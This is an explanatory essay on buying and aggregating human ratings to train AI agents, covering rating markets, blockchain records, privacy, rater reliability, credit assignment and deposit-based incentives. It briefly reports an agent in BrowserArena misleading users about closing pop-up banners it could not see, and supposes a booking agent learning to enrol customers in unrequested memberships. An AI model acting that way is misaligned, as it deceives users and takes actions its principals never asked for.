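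For the hotel task, a travel agent might write criteria that award points for cancelling the right booking before the deadline and deduct points for agreeing to anything the customer had not requested. If writing them took three hours at $100 an hour and a language model then used them to score 10,000 attempts, the human work would cost three cents per attempt. Adding the one to ten cents that *TRUST* allows for a language model's verdict would bring the total to between four and 13 cents, far below $2. A market could pay people to write criteria instead, but a smart contract that can check whether an answer is 0 or 1 has no similar way to check a page of text.

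Written criteria only cover what their author thought of. If the travel agent writing them had never seen a booking site enrol someone in a membership, they might leave out a rule against it, and the AI agent could learn to tick the enrolment box. Human raters would therefore still have a smaller but valuable job, because they could catch problems the criteria missed by reading some of the trajectories.

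### Records that outsiders can inspect

Secrecy is a weakness of RLHF as companies now practise it. Of the six model families that Chalkidis examined, only Anthropic's early project published its preference data, and disclosure has declined since. Outsiders generally can't tell who rated a model's outputs, what instructions the raters had or how often they disagreed. A public record of individual ratings would let outsiders see disagreements that are lost when only a single final label is kept.

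A company could publish its ratings without a blockchain, as Anthropic did. Neither a blockchain nor an ordinary website records what a developer does with the ratings after downloading them. Suppose a market collects 10,000 comparisons, and in 1,500 of them the raters reject an attempt because the agent ticked the membership box. The developer could delete those 1,500 as "low quality" and train on the rest. The blockchain would still show all 10,000 and would not reveal the deletion. Developers have good reasons to filter data, such as removing duplicates, so an outsider could not simply insist that they use every comparison.

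To close this gap, a developer would have to prove which ratings went into a training run. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) discuss taking a deposit from developers who promise to follow a community's decisions and slashing it if they fail to supply such proof. They judge that the methods for proving facts about training fall far short of what the most advanced models would need. Their August 2026 survey comes from a research group with funding from the blockchain industry, so their doubts are unlikely to come from hostility to the technology.

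### Private data in published trajectories

Publishing data is also riskier for agents than for chatbots, because agents' trajectories can contain customers' personal details and nobody can remove those details once they are on a blockchain. Storing only a hash there helps, but it does not protect a short, predictable record. If everything in a file is public except a four-digit booking code, a laptop can hash the file with each of the 10,000 possible codes almost instantly and see which hash matches.

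Encryption doesn't solve the problem either, because raters have to read the trajectory to judge it. Allen and colleagues suggest that data markets use special hardware that lets a program use data without revealing it to anyone, but this hardware cannot stop a person from photographing a screen. A vendor knows its raters' names and can sue them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. An anonymous rater can lose a stake, but only if someone traces the leak, and the leaked details might be worth more than the stake.

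Developers could blank out personal details before posting the trajectory, but some judgements depend on those details. For example, a rater can't tell whether the agent cancelled the right guest's room if every name is missing. Running the agent on invented customers and test accounts would be safer. This would work well for common tasks but less well for the unusual situations that real customers get into.

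### Whose values do the raters represent?

In early projects, companies relied on a narrow group of raters. Where Chalkidis found details, there were only 30 to 40, mostly highly educated and under 35. An open market could easily attract more people from more countries, which would help a developer find harms that a small group overlooks.

Even a varied pool of raters is unrepresentative, because people choose whether to join. Suppose that 30% of travellers fly often, and that 90% of them would welcome automatic enrolment in a loyalty scheme, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among all travellers, support is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. If frequent flyers make up 70% of the market's raters, support among raters is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. Most raters support the scheme although most travellers don't, even if everyone answers honestly, and recruiting ten times as many raters in the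 same way would not correct this. A developer who knew which raters flew often could give their answers less weight, as pollsters do, but people with anonymous accounts can give false information about themselves.

How much this matters depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, so it makes sense for a company to pick people who agree with it. Under "evidence", raters help the company find something out, which calls for expertise on questions of fact and a representative sample on questions about what the public wants. Under "authority", the raters' decision counts because of whom they represent, as a jury's does. Coyne argues that this requires a random or representative group and a company that agrees to be bound by the group's decision.

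Markets that promise to democratise AI claim to give raters something like authority, but their quality checks often fit the extension model. If a market pays raters for matching planted answers, whoever wrote those answers has decided what counts as good judgement. Planted questions make sense for facts, such as whether the agent cancelled the right night. For a question such as whether the agent should accept a free upgrade on a customer's behalf, they would train raters to give the question-writer's opinion. Coyne warns that a company could then appear to share responsibility for a model's behaviour while keeping most of the control.

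A reply to Olshansky, in *[Democratic inputs to AI] An Incentive To Label* raised much the same concern. Olshansky had proposed paying people to build public datasets that anyone could contribute to, and argued that aligning AI takes very high-quality data. The reply pointed out that "quality" could come to mean whatever suits a company's goals. Olshansky agreed, and said the design would encourage many different datasets for different needs. This would let communities with different values each have their own dataset, but a developer would still choose which one to use.

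Voting in proportion to tokens takes the decision away from one company and gives it to whoever holds the most tokens. Allen and colleagues call such voting inherently plutocratic. One alternative gives each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens, so 10,000 tokens bring 100 votes. But an owner who splits those tokens evenly among 100 accounts gets 10 votes from each, or 1,000 in total. The rule therefore works only if someone checks that each account belongs to a different person, which many blockchain users oppose on privacy grounds.

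### A small experiment with a large proposal

Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect rater quality directly to blockchains. They gave ten university graduates a 20-question test of rational thinking and grouped them by score. The participants then judged whether each of GPT-4's 25 answers to similar multiple-choice questions was correct, and later judged them again. A psychology PhD student supplied the reference labels.

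| | Higher scorers | Lower scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements that stayed the same the second time | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Average disagreement with the reference labels | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The difference is large, but the lower scorers' numbers are odd. Someone who tossed a coin both times would repeat about half of their judgements, so 0.45 is slightly worse than chance, yet this group matched the reference labels 66% of the time. If each answer independently had a 66% chance of being right, they would repeat about 55% of their judgements (0.66² + 0.34²). Luck could explain the shortfall in such a small group. Alsagheer and colleagues do not report how many people were in each group, and they call the better group "legal experts" in their results although they describe no legal training.

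The experiment also tested people on rationality puzzles and then had them mark answers to such puzzles. Unsurprisingly, those who could solve the puzzles were better markers. This supports screening raters for tasks with right answers, but is little help in deciding who should judge whether an agent was considerate or too pushy.

Blockchain comes in only at the end of the paper, where Alsagheer and colleagues propose that decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups run through smart contracts and members' votes, should recruit, rank and pay raters according to their past reliability. Contracts would settle disputes and remove consistently biased raters. They did not test any of this. A vendor could also screen raters and track their reliability, and would find it easier than a DAO would to stop a rejected applicant from returning under another name.

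### Has community control been tried?

AI companies have experimented with letting the public influence a model's values. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved Anthropic, members of the public suggested and voted on principles for a model to follow. Allen and colleagues report that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. OpenAI funded similar experiments, including Inclusive.AI, which used voting rules from DAOs to involve underserved groups.

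These trials show that a company can use public judgements to train a model without a blockchain, but they have not led companies to hand over control. Allen and colleagues conclude that community governance of alignment "has been explored but not put into practice". They blame the difficulty of combining conflicting values and AI companies' lack of commercial reasons to give up power. A blockchain does not remove either obstacle. A year earlier, Chalkidis examined the companies' own documents and found no mainstream developer using such methods in its regular work.

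### What could a signed log or an auditor do?

A company could make its ratings tamper-evident with an ordinary log. Each rater would sign an answer with a private key and receive a signed receipt from the company. Every day, the company would hash each answer, repeatedly combine and hash the results in pairs until one hash was left, and publish that hash. Changing any answer would change the final hash. To check that an answer was among a million others, a rater would need only about 20 intermediate hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. If the company left an answer out, the rater's receipt would prove that the company had accepted it.

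Allen and colleagues point to certificate transparency, an existing system that uses logs of this type to keep a public record of the certificates that identify websites. The main weakness of these logs is that a company could show different versions to different people, though independent organisations can detect this by comparing the hashes they receive. A blockchain has this protection built in because its computers have to agree on one version.

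An outside auditor could check things that neither kind of record shows. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor could read the original trajectories, contact a sample of raters to confirm that they exist, and compare the log with the files the developer trained on, which would expose the 1,500 missing comparisons. But the company would have to agree to the audit and might pick a lenient auditor, so the public would have to trust the auditor instead of the company.

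A blockchain is most useful for paying raters. In their review of data markets, Allen and colleagues found that many platforms use blockchains to process payments, but that it was unclear what else decentralisation did for them. A smart contract can hold the developer's fee until the raters have answered, but so can an escrow service wherever it is willing to operate, so the contract is most useful to raters whom banks and payment companies do not serve.

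## How do many ratings become a training signal for an agent?

However a developer buys ratings, they come from many people, and some contradict each other. Training algorithms work by increasing a score, so the developer has to turn the ratings into a score for each piece of behaviour. This is fairly simple for a chatbot, because raters read two responses and pick one. It is harder for an agent, which may take hundreds of actions before there is a result to judge.

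### Why agents are hard to rate

Reading a long trajectory properly takes much more time than most rating jobs allow. For *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a team at NVIDIA had people label every step of AI agents' work on 305 computer tasks, and each rater spent between five and 20 hours on a task. In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), paid raters compared recordings of two web agents attempting the same task. They took 57 seconds on average to choose between them, which is too little time to check many steps.

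An agent can also take a bad step and still reach a good outcome, like the hotel agent that cancelled in time but ticked the membership box. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) therefore had six experts answer separate questions about each trajectory, covering whether the agent reached its goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating the same actions. An agent that bought the right product along with several irrelevant ones could be credited with reaching its goal and still be marked down for the unnecessary purchases.

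In *BrowserArena*, users' votes ranked an agent built on the DeepSeek-R1 model first out of five. When Anupam and colleagues investigated the individual steps that users marked as wrong, they found that this agent regularly misled users about having closed pop-up banners. It couldn't see the banners because the model did not accept images. The votes alone would not have revealed this problem. R1's lead may also be luck, since the ranking is based on only 109 comparisons.

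Even a fair score for a whole attempt doesn't show which actions led to it. This is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose the hotel agent takes 40 actions in attempt B, and ticking the box is the only bad one. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a low score makes all 40 actions less likely, including the correct click on "cancel". The good actions slowly become likely again over many attempts, because they also appear in attempts that score well. If the agent ticks the box half the time, ticking it lowers the score by 0.2 points, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes about 400 attempts for the difference in average score to reach twice its standard error. A rater who marks individual steps could point out the mistake after one attempt.

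### Outcomes, steps and comparisons

Raters can judge the hotel agent in three main ways:

| What raters judge | Question in the hotel example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Did the agent cancel the booking? | Quick, and software can often check it | Misses the membership box |
| Each step | Was this click right? (40 times) | Locates the mistake | Slow, and some steps are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong |
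| Two attempts side by side | Is A or B better? | Raters need no scale, and can count side effects | Gives neither the size of the difference nor the reason |

Outcomes are the cheapest feedback to collect, because an agent already in use produces them without paid raters. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained on logs of real shopping conversations. The researchers, some of whom work at the Chinese retailer JD.com, first rewarded the agent for giving a high rank in its recommendations to the product the customer eventually bought. But purchases are rare and come late, and they don't show which of the agent's replies helped.

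The team therefore also used what customers typed next, such as a complaint that the agent had ignored a requirement. They showed the complaint to a copy of the model, which then estimated how likely each word of the agent's reply should have been. Training moved the agent towards those estimates, so a single complaint could correct a reply word by word. This worked better than the methods the team compared it with and required no labelling. But customers only complain about what they notice, and a traveller might not notice an unwanted membership until the first bill.

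Step ratings make credit assignment much easier. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training from verbal feedback, reports that feedback on each step of a model's reasoning works substantially better than feedback on the final answer alone. According to the survey, step ratings are also expensive and hard to define when nobody can tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

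The 67,264 human labels in the *OSWorld-Pro* project took more than 5,000 hours, or about four and a half minutes each. At $50 an hour, the median advertised rate for AI trainers, that work would cost $250,000, or roughly $820 per task. Wang and colleagues also had a language model label the same trajectories, for about $250 in total.

The model was nearly as good as a second human at identifying which part of the task a step was aimed at, scoring 97.0 out of 100 against 98.4. On whether the step made progress, it scored 74.7 against 94.1. It did worst at judging whether that part of the task was possible at all, scoring 61.9 against 91.6. A training algorithm would need to know which steps made progress, so the model's labels are a poor substitute for human ones for that purpose. People also agreed with one another less on these two questions than on a step's aim, although their agreement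 was high on all three. Wang and colleagues built the labels to evaluate agents and leave training on them to future work.

*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) used human judgements of individual steps to train a model. People accepted or rejected the outputs of characters in a simulated society. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the accepted outputs, then applied DPO to pairs of accepted and rejected ones.

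*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a second model, without step labels, to advise the agent partway through a task. The adviser receives a reward if the agent then succeeds, while the agent itself stays unchanged. Over many tasks, the adviser learns which advice helps. It would learn to warn against the membership box only if the final check looked for memberships.

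With comparisons, raters don't have to decide what a "6 out of 7" means, but scores and comparisons may not measure the same thing. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same chatbot answers. In 58% of 500 human comparisons, the scores implied a different verdict from the direct choice. Some of these mismatches involved ties, such as when two answers each scored 5 but raters preferred one of them side by side. Raters also seemed to favour denser answers when scoring them individually and more accurate answers when comparing them.

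Ties also lower agreement when people rate agents. Raters in *BrowserArena* agreed only 57.6% of the time, but 83% once Anupam and colleagues excluded tie votes. Raters mostly agreed on which agent was better but disagreed on whether the difference was large enough to matter. Developers who don't allow ties will get more agreement, but some of the choices will reflect differences that raters considered trivial.

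A comparison of whole attempts can still teach a reward model about single steps. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use a common method. The reward model scores every step, and the sum of those scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula:

score of attempt B = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₄₀

If raters keep choosing attempts without a ticked box over similar attempts with one, the reward model can best fit their choices by giving the tick a low score. The comparisons also use short segments instead of whole trajectories, so fewer steps could explain each choice.

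### One good rater against two weak ones

Suppose three raters compare the hotel attempts. From past work, the developer knows that the first is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. The first prefers A and the other two prefer B. A majority vote would give B, but the probabilities favour A if the raters make their mistakes independently:

- If A is better, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
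- If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The votes are four times as likely if A is better as they are if B is. If the developer had no reason to favour either attempt beforehand, the odds that A is better are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

Larger groups are easier to calculate with odds. A rater who is right with probability p contributes odds of p/(1 − p), which is 9 for the first rater and 1.5 for each of the others. Multiplying the odds on A's side and dividing by those on B's side gives 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, or 4 to 1 in favor of A. It would take six independent 60% raters to outvote the 90% rater, because 1.5⁵ is about 7.6, which is less than 9, and 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. A rater who guesses at random contributes odds of 1 and has no influence.

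These odds depend on the raters voting independently. If the third rater copied the second, their two votes would be worth one, and the odds on A would rise to 9/1.5, or 6 to 1. The *TRUST* auditing system weights votes by stake instead of by accuracy, so a rater with a large stake has the same influence whether they are right 90% or 50% of the time.

The developer can train the reward model on an 80% chance that A is better, rather than treating A as certainly better. The pair then changes the reward model less than a unanimous verdict would.

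### Estimating reliability without known answers

A developer can estimate a rater's accuracy by planting questions with known answers, but the estimate is rough unless the rater answers many of them. For a rater who is right 90% of the time, the standard error after ten questions is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or about 9 percentage points. Many comparisons also have no answer the developer could know in advance.

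The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that uses only the raters' answers to one another's questions. It rests on the idea that good raters tend to agree with other good raters, while the mistakes of poor ones are scattered. As *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) explains, the computer alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current estimates of the raters' reliability to work out how probable each answer is.
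2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate how often each rater is right.

Suppose the same three raters compare 100 pairs, but we don't know that their reliabilities are 90%, 60% and 60%. On average, all three will agree on 34 pairs, the good rater will disagree with the other two on 18, and each weak rater will disagree with the other two on 24.

The developer can start by treating the majority's answer as correct. The good rater then appears to be right on 82 pairs and each weak rater on 76, so they look almost equally reliable. Repeating the two steps separates them, because the weak raters agree with the good one more often than with each other. After several hundred rounds, which take a computer a fraction of a second, the estimated accuracies settle at 90%, 60% and 60%. The developer now accepts the good rater's answer on the 18 pairs where both weak raters disagreed with it, which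 raises the share of correct answers from 79% under majority voting to 90%.

In practice, 100 pairs would be far too few. The two weak raters agree on 52 pairs, but two people tossing coins would agree on about 50, and chance could easily move that number by five. The developer would need thousands of shared pairs or many more raters. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method's error rate falls exponentially as the crowd provides more evidence, but also shows that the method has pitfalls compared with majority voting. For example, if most raters share a misunderstanding, the method can rate them as skilled because they agree.

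The full method describes each rater with a table of error rates instead of a single number, which can show, for example, that a rater often answers "no difference" when one attempt is clearly better. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 people. The average reliability was 0.646, while random guessing among the three possible answers would give 0.33. The method classed 29% of pairs as ties, up from 12% when all raters were weighted equally. The team dropped the ties and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed.

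The improvement in the trained models was modest and uneven. On Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, the win rate of a small Llama model trained with DPO rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Just discarding the comparisons that raters felt least sure about raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, about half of its full gain. Developers should probably try this simpler step first.

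The raters with the lowest estimates had mostly labelled very few pairs, so the method had little evidence about them. An open market would have the same problem with newcomers and with anyone who keeps changing accounts, but a market on a blockchain would at least record which account gave each answer. Chhan and colleagues point out that many public datasets of human preferences omit this information. Without it, nobody can estimate the reliability of individual raters.

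### Three earlier experiments with crowds

The best-known experiments on training agents from crowds came before most of today's language-model agents, and used simulated robots, video games and driving.

Chhan and colleagues tested whether weighting raters helps an agent learn. Their method measures how the raters' answers vary together and gives more weight to raters whose answers fit the main pattern. It is closely related to the Dawid–Skene method. They simulated 300 crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters, most of whom made mistakes on 15% to 40% of pairs. Weighting beat majority voting in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. It helped most when raters differed widely in quality.

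The researchers then trained simulated robots to walk and run, using labels from a crowd of 15. When they picked a crowd for which weighting reduced mistakes by about four points, robots trained on the weighted labels did better on all three tasks than robots trained on majority votes. The advantage was smaller with a crowd for which weighting made little difference. A small reduction in errors may add up because each round of training builds on the last.

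All the raters were simulated, and they made independent mistakes, as the method assumes. Every rater also had to label every pair. In a real market, paying 15 raters $2 each would make one comparison cost $30.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. On a left-turn driving task, the team compared three ways of collecting labels. The first group of workers saw only a description of the task, while the second also had five examples that experts had worked through. In the third setting, the team also discarded labels from work that did badly on questions with known expert answers. The team rewrote instructions when it noticed common mistakes. Each addition improved accuracy, and the full process reached 98% agreement with the experts.

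Agents trained on the crowd's comparisons then succeeded in 71% of attempts across three driving tasks. Agents trained on a carefully written reward formula that balanced eight factors succeeded in 70%, and those trained on labels that software produced automatically succeeded in 63%. The results were less even elsewhere. In the game Breakout, the crowd-trained agent averaged 33.5 points, compared with 3 for the agent trained on the software's labels and 79.9 for the one trained on the game's own score. Each of these figures is an average of only three training runs. The experiment is still encouraging for a ratings market because ordinary workers did well once they had good examples and someone checked their work.

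*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) instead uses human feedback to choose where a robot explores. Its method, Human Guided Exploration, shows people two situations that the robot has reached and asks which is closer to the goal, such as opening a kitchen cabinet. A model learns from the answers which situations look promising. The robot then returns to one of them and tries random actions from there.

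The robot learns how to act from records of its own movements. If a series of movements ended with the microwave open, it is a correct example of how to open the microwave, whatever the raters thought. A rater's wrong answer therefore sends the robot to explore in the wrong place but doesn't teach it a wrong action. In MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, Torne explains that an agent rewarded directly for matching noisy feedback "would take the reward function too seriously".

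The team collected 2,678 answers from 109 people in 13 countries, who took less than two minutes on average to give 30 answers. A robot in a simulated kitchen learned better from these answers than from artificial labels or from 1,670 answers by four people, though the larger crowd gave both more answers and more varied ones. When the researchers added errors to simulated feedback, training slowed but still succeeded.

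The method would be harder to use for the hotel agent. The agent can't practise on real bookings the way a robot can practise opening a cabinet thousands of times, so the developer would need a copy of the booking site. Attempts A and B also both end with a cancelled room, so the agent would learn to treat them as equally good unless the developer defined the goal as "cancelled, with no new membership".

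### When raters want different things

Everything so far assumes that one attempt really is better. This is reasonable for facts, such as whether the agent cancelled the right night. In Coyne's terms, when raters supply evidence about a fact or stand in for the designers, a developer can treat disagreement as noise and settle on one answer. If the question is what the public finds acceptable, the developer should keep the percentage, because it shows how opinion is split. If raters have authority to decide, how to combine their votes is a question of fairness that developers can't settle with statistics. Majority rule is a common starting point, partly because people who lose one vote may win another.

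Averaging can hide how much the minority loses. Suppose 60% of raters want the agent to accept free upgrades on a customer's behalf and 40% don't. A reward model fitted to their choices scores accepting ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than declining, which correctly reflects a mild majority. Training an agent to maximise its score exaggerates that majority. Under the training objective in the first section, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that accepts half the time, the best policy has odds of exp(0.41/0.1), or roughly 60 to 1, in favour of accepting. The agent would accept about 98% of upgrades, and the 40% who didn't want this would almost never get what they wanted.

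Weighting by reliability can make this worse. A method that assumes one correct answer will treat someone who consistently holds a minority view as a poor rater and reduce that person's influence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests separating inconsistency from real differences by checking whether each rater answers the same question consistently. The developer could repeat a question later, reword it or swap the order of the options. A rater who keeps giving the same unusual answer probably means it, while one whose answer changes with the wording may not have a firm view. But the developer has to pay for the extra questions.

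Chhan and colleagues look for minorities by examining which raters agree with each other. They simulated 15 raters judging a one-legged robot, 11 of whom wanted it to run forward and four to jump high. Early in training, their method's weights separated the two groups, although the researchers had given it no information that groups existed. With 150 raters, divided 110 to 40, the researchers could sort the raters automatically and produce separate labels for each group. The labels matched the majority's preferences in every case and the minority's in about 99% of cases.

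Later in training, the data no longer showed two groups of raters. The robot had learned to run and jump at the same time, so both groups preferred the same attempts, even though their wishes had not changed. Similarly, a developer who only shows raters hotel trajectories without upgrades will not discover that the raters disagree about upgrades.

After finding a minority, the developer still has to decide what to do about it. They could train separate agents, let customers choose, or look for a compromise, and Chhan and colleagues leave this open. The pattern of ratings also doesn't show why a group differs, since four people who honestly like jumping can produce the same pattern as four who have agreed to lie. The mathematics that Chhan and colleagues borrowed was designed partly to detect groups trying to push a result away from the truth.

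### When the agent has already changed

Ratings take time to arrive, and the agent may change while the developer waits. Suppose version 1 of the hotel agent ticks the membership box in half its attempts. By the time raters have judged 1,000 of those attempts, version 2 ticks the box only 2% of the time but has started cancelling without reading the terms. The old ratings still describe version 1 accurately, but they mostly concern a mistake the agent now rarely makes. The reward model hasn't been trained on the new mistake, so it may score it wrongly.

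The problem is more serious when the developer trains the agent directly on feedback about its actions. Cursor, whose coding tool suggests code as people type, says its training calculation works only if the suggestions come from the model being trained, so the company needs new reactions from users after each update. When it described the process, releasing a new version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

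Developers can partly correct for an update by reweighting old attempts by how much more or less likely the new agent is to make them. This becomes unreliable for long trajectories because the adjustments for each action multiply together, so a handful of old attempts can determine the whole result. For example, an attempt with 40 actions counts 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, times as much if the new agent is 10% more likely to take each action, and only about 0.015 times as much if it is 10% less likely.

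Another option is to choose more carefully what people rate. Yuan and colleagues include a setting that favours recent behaviour when selecting segments for raters. Torne and colleagues' method can tolerate longer delays because the robot keeps exploring while it waits for answers. They found that asking people less often reduced the number of answers needed but increased the amount of practice, which is easy to add in simulation but can take days on a real robot.

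Some companies now avoid most of the wait by learning from their users. Cursor turns people's reactions to its coding agent into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. At the fastest pace reported for *OSWorld-Pro*, a paid rater would label only one trajectory in that time, so a ratings market would struggle to keep up. It could still supply comparisons for a reward model that lasts through several updates, or have people look for problems that users miss, such as the membership box.

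## Does a deposit make raters careful?

All the methods for combining ratings need at least some people to look at the trajectories, and paid raters don't always look. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed four contractors. Three worked for OpenAI, on projects that can involve more than 10,000 people. One said that people there are fired "all the time" for using AI. Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

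The fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, either chose outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. One such rater probably does make little difference, but every other rater could reason the same way.

### How common are AI-written answers?

Four anonymous interviews can't show how common the problem is. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed some that came from AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. Nine of the 155 used AI to help fill in the survey, which had not asked them to avoid it.

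The survey counts only what researchers noticed. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two studies of the workers themselves. In 2023, Veselovsky's team estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang's team, 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they used such models for open-ended questions.

All these figures concern written answers, and a rater who only clicks "A" or "B" leaves less evidence of using AI. Of the 44 researchers who noticed AI use, 28 mentioned a machine-like writing style and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. A click has no writing style, and a rater can avoid suspicious speed by waiting before answering. Some researchers disabled copying and pasting, but a rater could still photograph the screen and send the picture to a chatbot.

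Velutharambath and colleagues note that AI use matters less for factual tasks than for studies of people's own judgements. A chatbot may well be as good as a tired person at checking whether an agent cancelled the right night. But the developer could have bought the chatbot's verdict directly for a few cents instead of paying a rater $2 for it. The developer would also have known where the verdict came from, and would not have counted three copies of one model's opinion as the opinions of three people.

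Companies that supply raters deal with this partly by having other people review the work. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions, since raters who know the signs can hide them. Smart contracts are a poor fit for this approach because anyone can read their rules. Blockchain designs mostly rely on deposits instead.

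### From deposit to penalty

A typical scheme has six steps:

1. The rater deposits a stake.
2. The rater judges the item and sends the contract a hash of the answer, combined with a long random number and the rater's account address.
3. After the deadline, the rater discloses the answer and the random number, and the contract checks that they produce the same hash.
4. The contract counts the votes and treats the majority's answer as correct.
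5. Raters who match the majority receive a reward, while the others may lose part of their stake.
6. The contract raises or lowers each rater's reputation, which can affect later penalties or the choice of future work.

Steps 2 and 3 are the commit-reveal procedure, which stops raters from copying votes. Without the random number, anyone could work out a two-option answer from its hash, as with the four-digit booking code. Including the account address in the hash stops a second rater from copying the hash and then reusing the answer and number once the first rater discloses them.

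The contract must also penalize raters who never disclose their answers. Otherwise, a rater who saw the first two raters disclose the opposite answer could stay silent to protect their stake.

None of this shows that a rater opened the file or that the raters worked separately. Two friends can agree on an answer by text message before either commits. In *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use commit-reveal in a system where several parties run the same benchmark on a model and report its score. They acknowledge that the procedure cannot guarantee honest work off the blockchain, and that "coordinated reports can agree yet remain biased".

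Raters who have never met can make the same mistakes if they all ask the same chatbot. Suppose three people each judge a step wrongly 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 10.4% of cases (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If all three paste the step into one chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time and gives each of them the same answer, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases. The votes are also unanimous, so nobody loses any stake. Adding 30 more raters who use the same chatbot wouldn't help. In the statistical terms that Yang and colleagues use, the error of an average has two parts:

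mean squared error = variance + bias²

More reports can reduce the variance, but they leave a shared bias unchanged.

### Why it can pay to approve everything

Huang and colleagues worked out the payments for such a scheme in the October 2025 version of *TRUST*. Their raters approve or reject individual steps in a model's reasoning. The votes are used to audit the reasoning rather than to train an agent, but a developer could use the same payment rule to collect training data.

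In their example, a correct vote earns 6 tokens. A wrong vote carries a risk of losing 8, and for a rater with the worst possible reputation that risk is 0.5. An honest rater who is wrong 30% of the time can therefore expect at least

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3.0 tokens per item.

Someone who always votes wrongly loses 4 tokens per item at the same slashing rate. Huang and colleagues calculate that an honest rater who judges one item a minute for 24 hours (1,440 items) has less than a 1 in 10⁸⁰ chance of failing to make a profit. The calculation assumes that mistakes on different items are independent, so it does not cover a rater who misunderstood the instructions and got a whole category wrong.

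The larger gap in the argument is that it compares honest raters with people who are always wrong, and a lazy rater can be right most of the time. Huang and colleagues say that 70–85% of reasoning steps are typically sound. If 80% are sound, someone who approves everything without reading can expect

0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 tokens per item.

That is a third more than the honest rater earns, for almost no work. If 85% of steps are sound, approving everything earns 4.5 tokens. The two strategies earn the same only at the bottom of the range, where 70% of steps are sound.

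Huang and colleagues recognise that approving everything is profitable, but expect it to stop paying once the rater's reputation has fallen far enough. Their formula for reputation is

new reputation = (1 − γ) × old reputation + γ × (1 if the vote was correct, otherwise 0)

where γ sets how quickly reputation changes. Over time, this settles around the share of votes that were correct, so the person who approves everything ends up with about 0.8 and the honest rater with about 0.7. In the paper's example, a perfect reputation lowers the risk of slashing after a wrong vote from 0.5 to 0.2. The risk would be 0.26 for the person who approves everything and 0.29 for the honest rater. They would earn about 4.4 and 3.5 tokens per item, so reputation narrows the gap slightly but doesn't close it.

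A larger penalty widens the gap because it falls on wrong votes, and the honest rater casts more of them than the person who approves everything. With a penalty of 16 tokens instead of 8, and the slashing risk back at 0.5, the honest rater earns 1.8 tokens per item and the person who approves everything earns 3.2. A penalty of 48 tokens would reduce the profit from approving everything to zero, but the honest rater would then lose 3 tokens per item.

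Deposits work better against random clicking. At the original values, someone who tosses a coin is right half the time and earns an average of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 × 0.5 = 1.0 token per item. (The guessers in Huang and colleagues' simulation lose money, so the simulation presumably used different values.) A penalty just above 12 tokens turns this into a loss, while an honest rater still earns about 2.4 tokens per item. Honest newcomers would need some patience, because with a 30% error rate and a slashing risk of 0.5, they have an 80% chance of at least one penalty in their first ten items.

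For comparisons such as the two hotel attempts, the developer can randomly swap which attempt appears as A. Someone who always clicks A is then right only half the time, like the coin-tosser. This doesn't work for judgements of single steps or questions such as "Did the agent do anything wrong?", because they have no order to swap.

### When other raters stop reading

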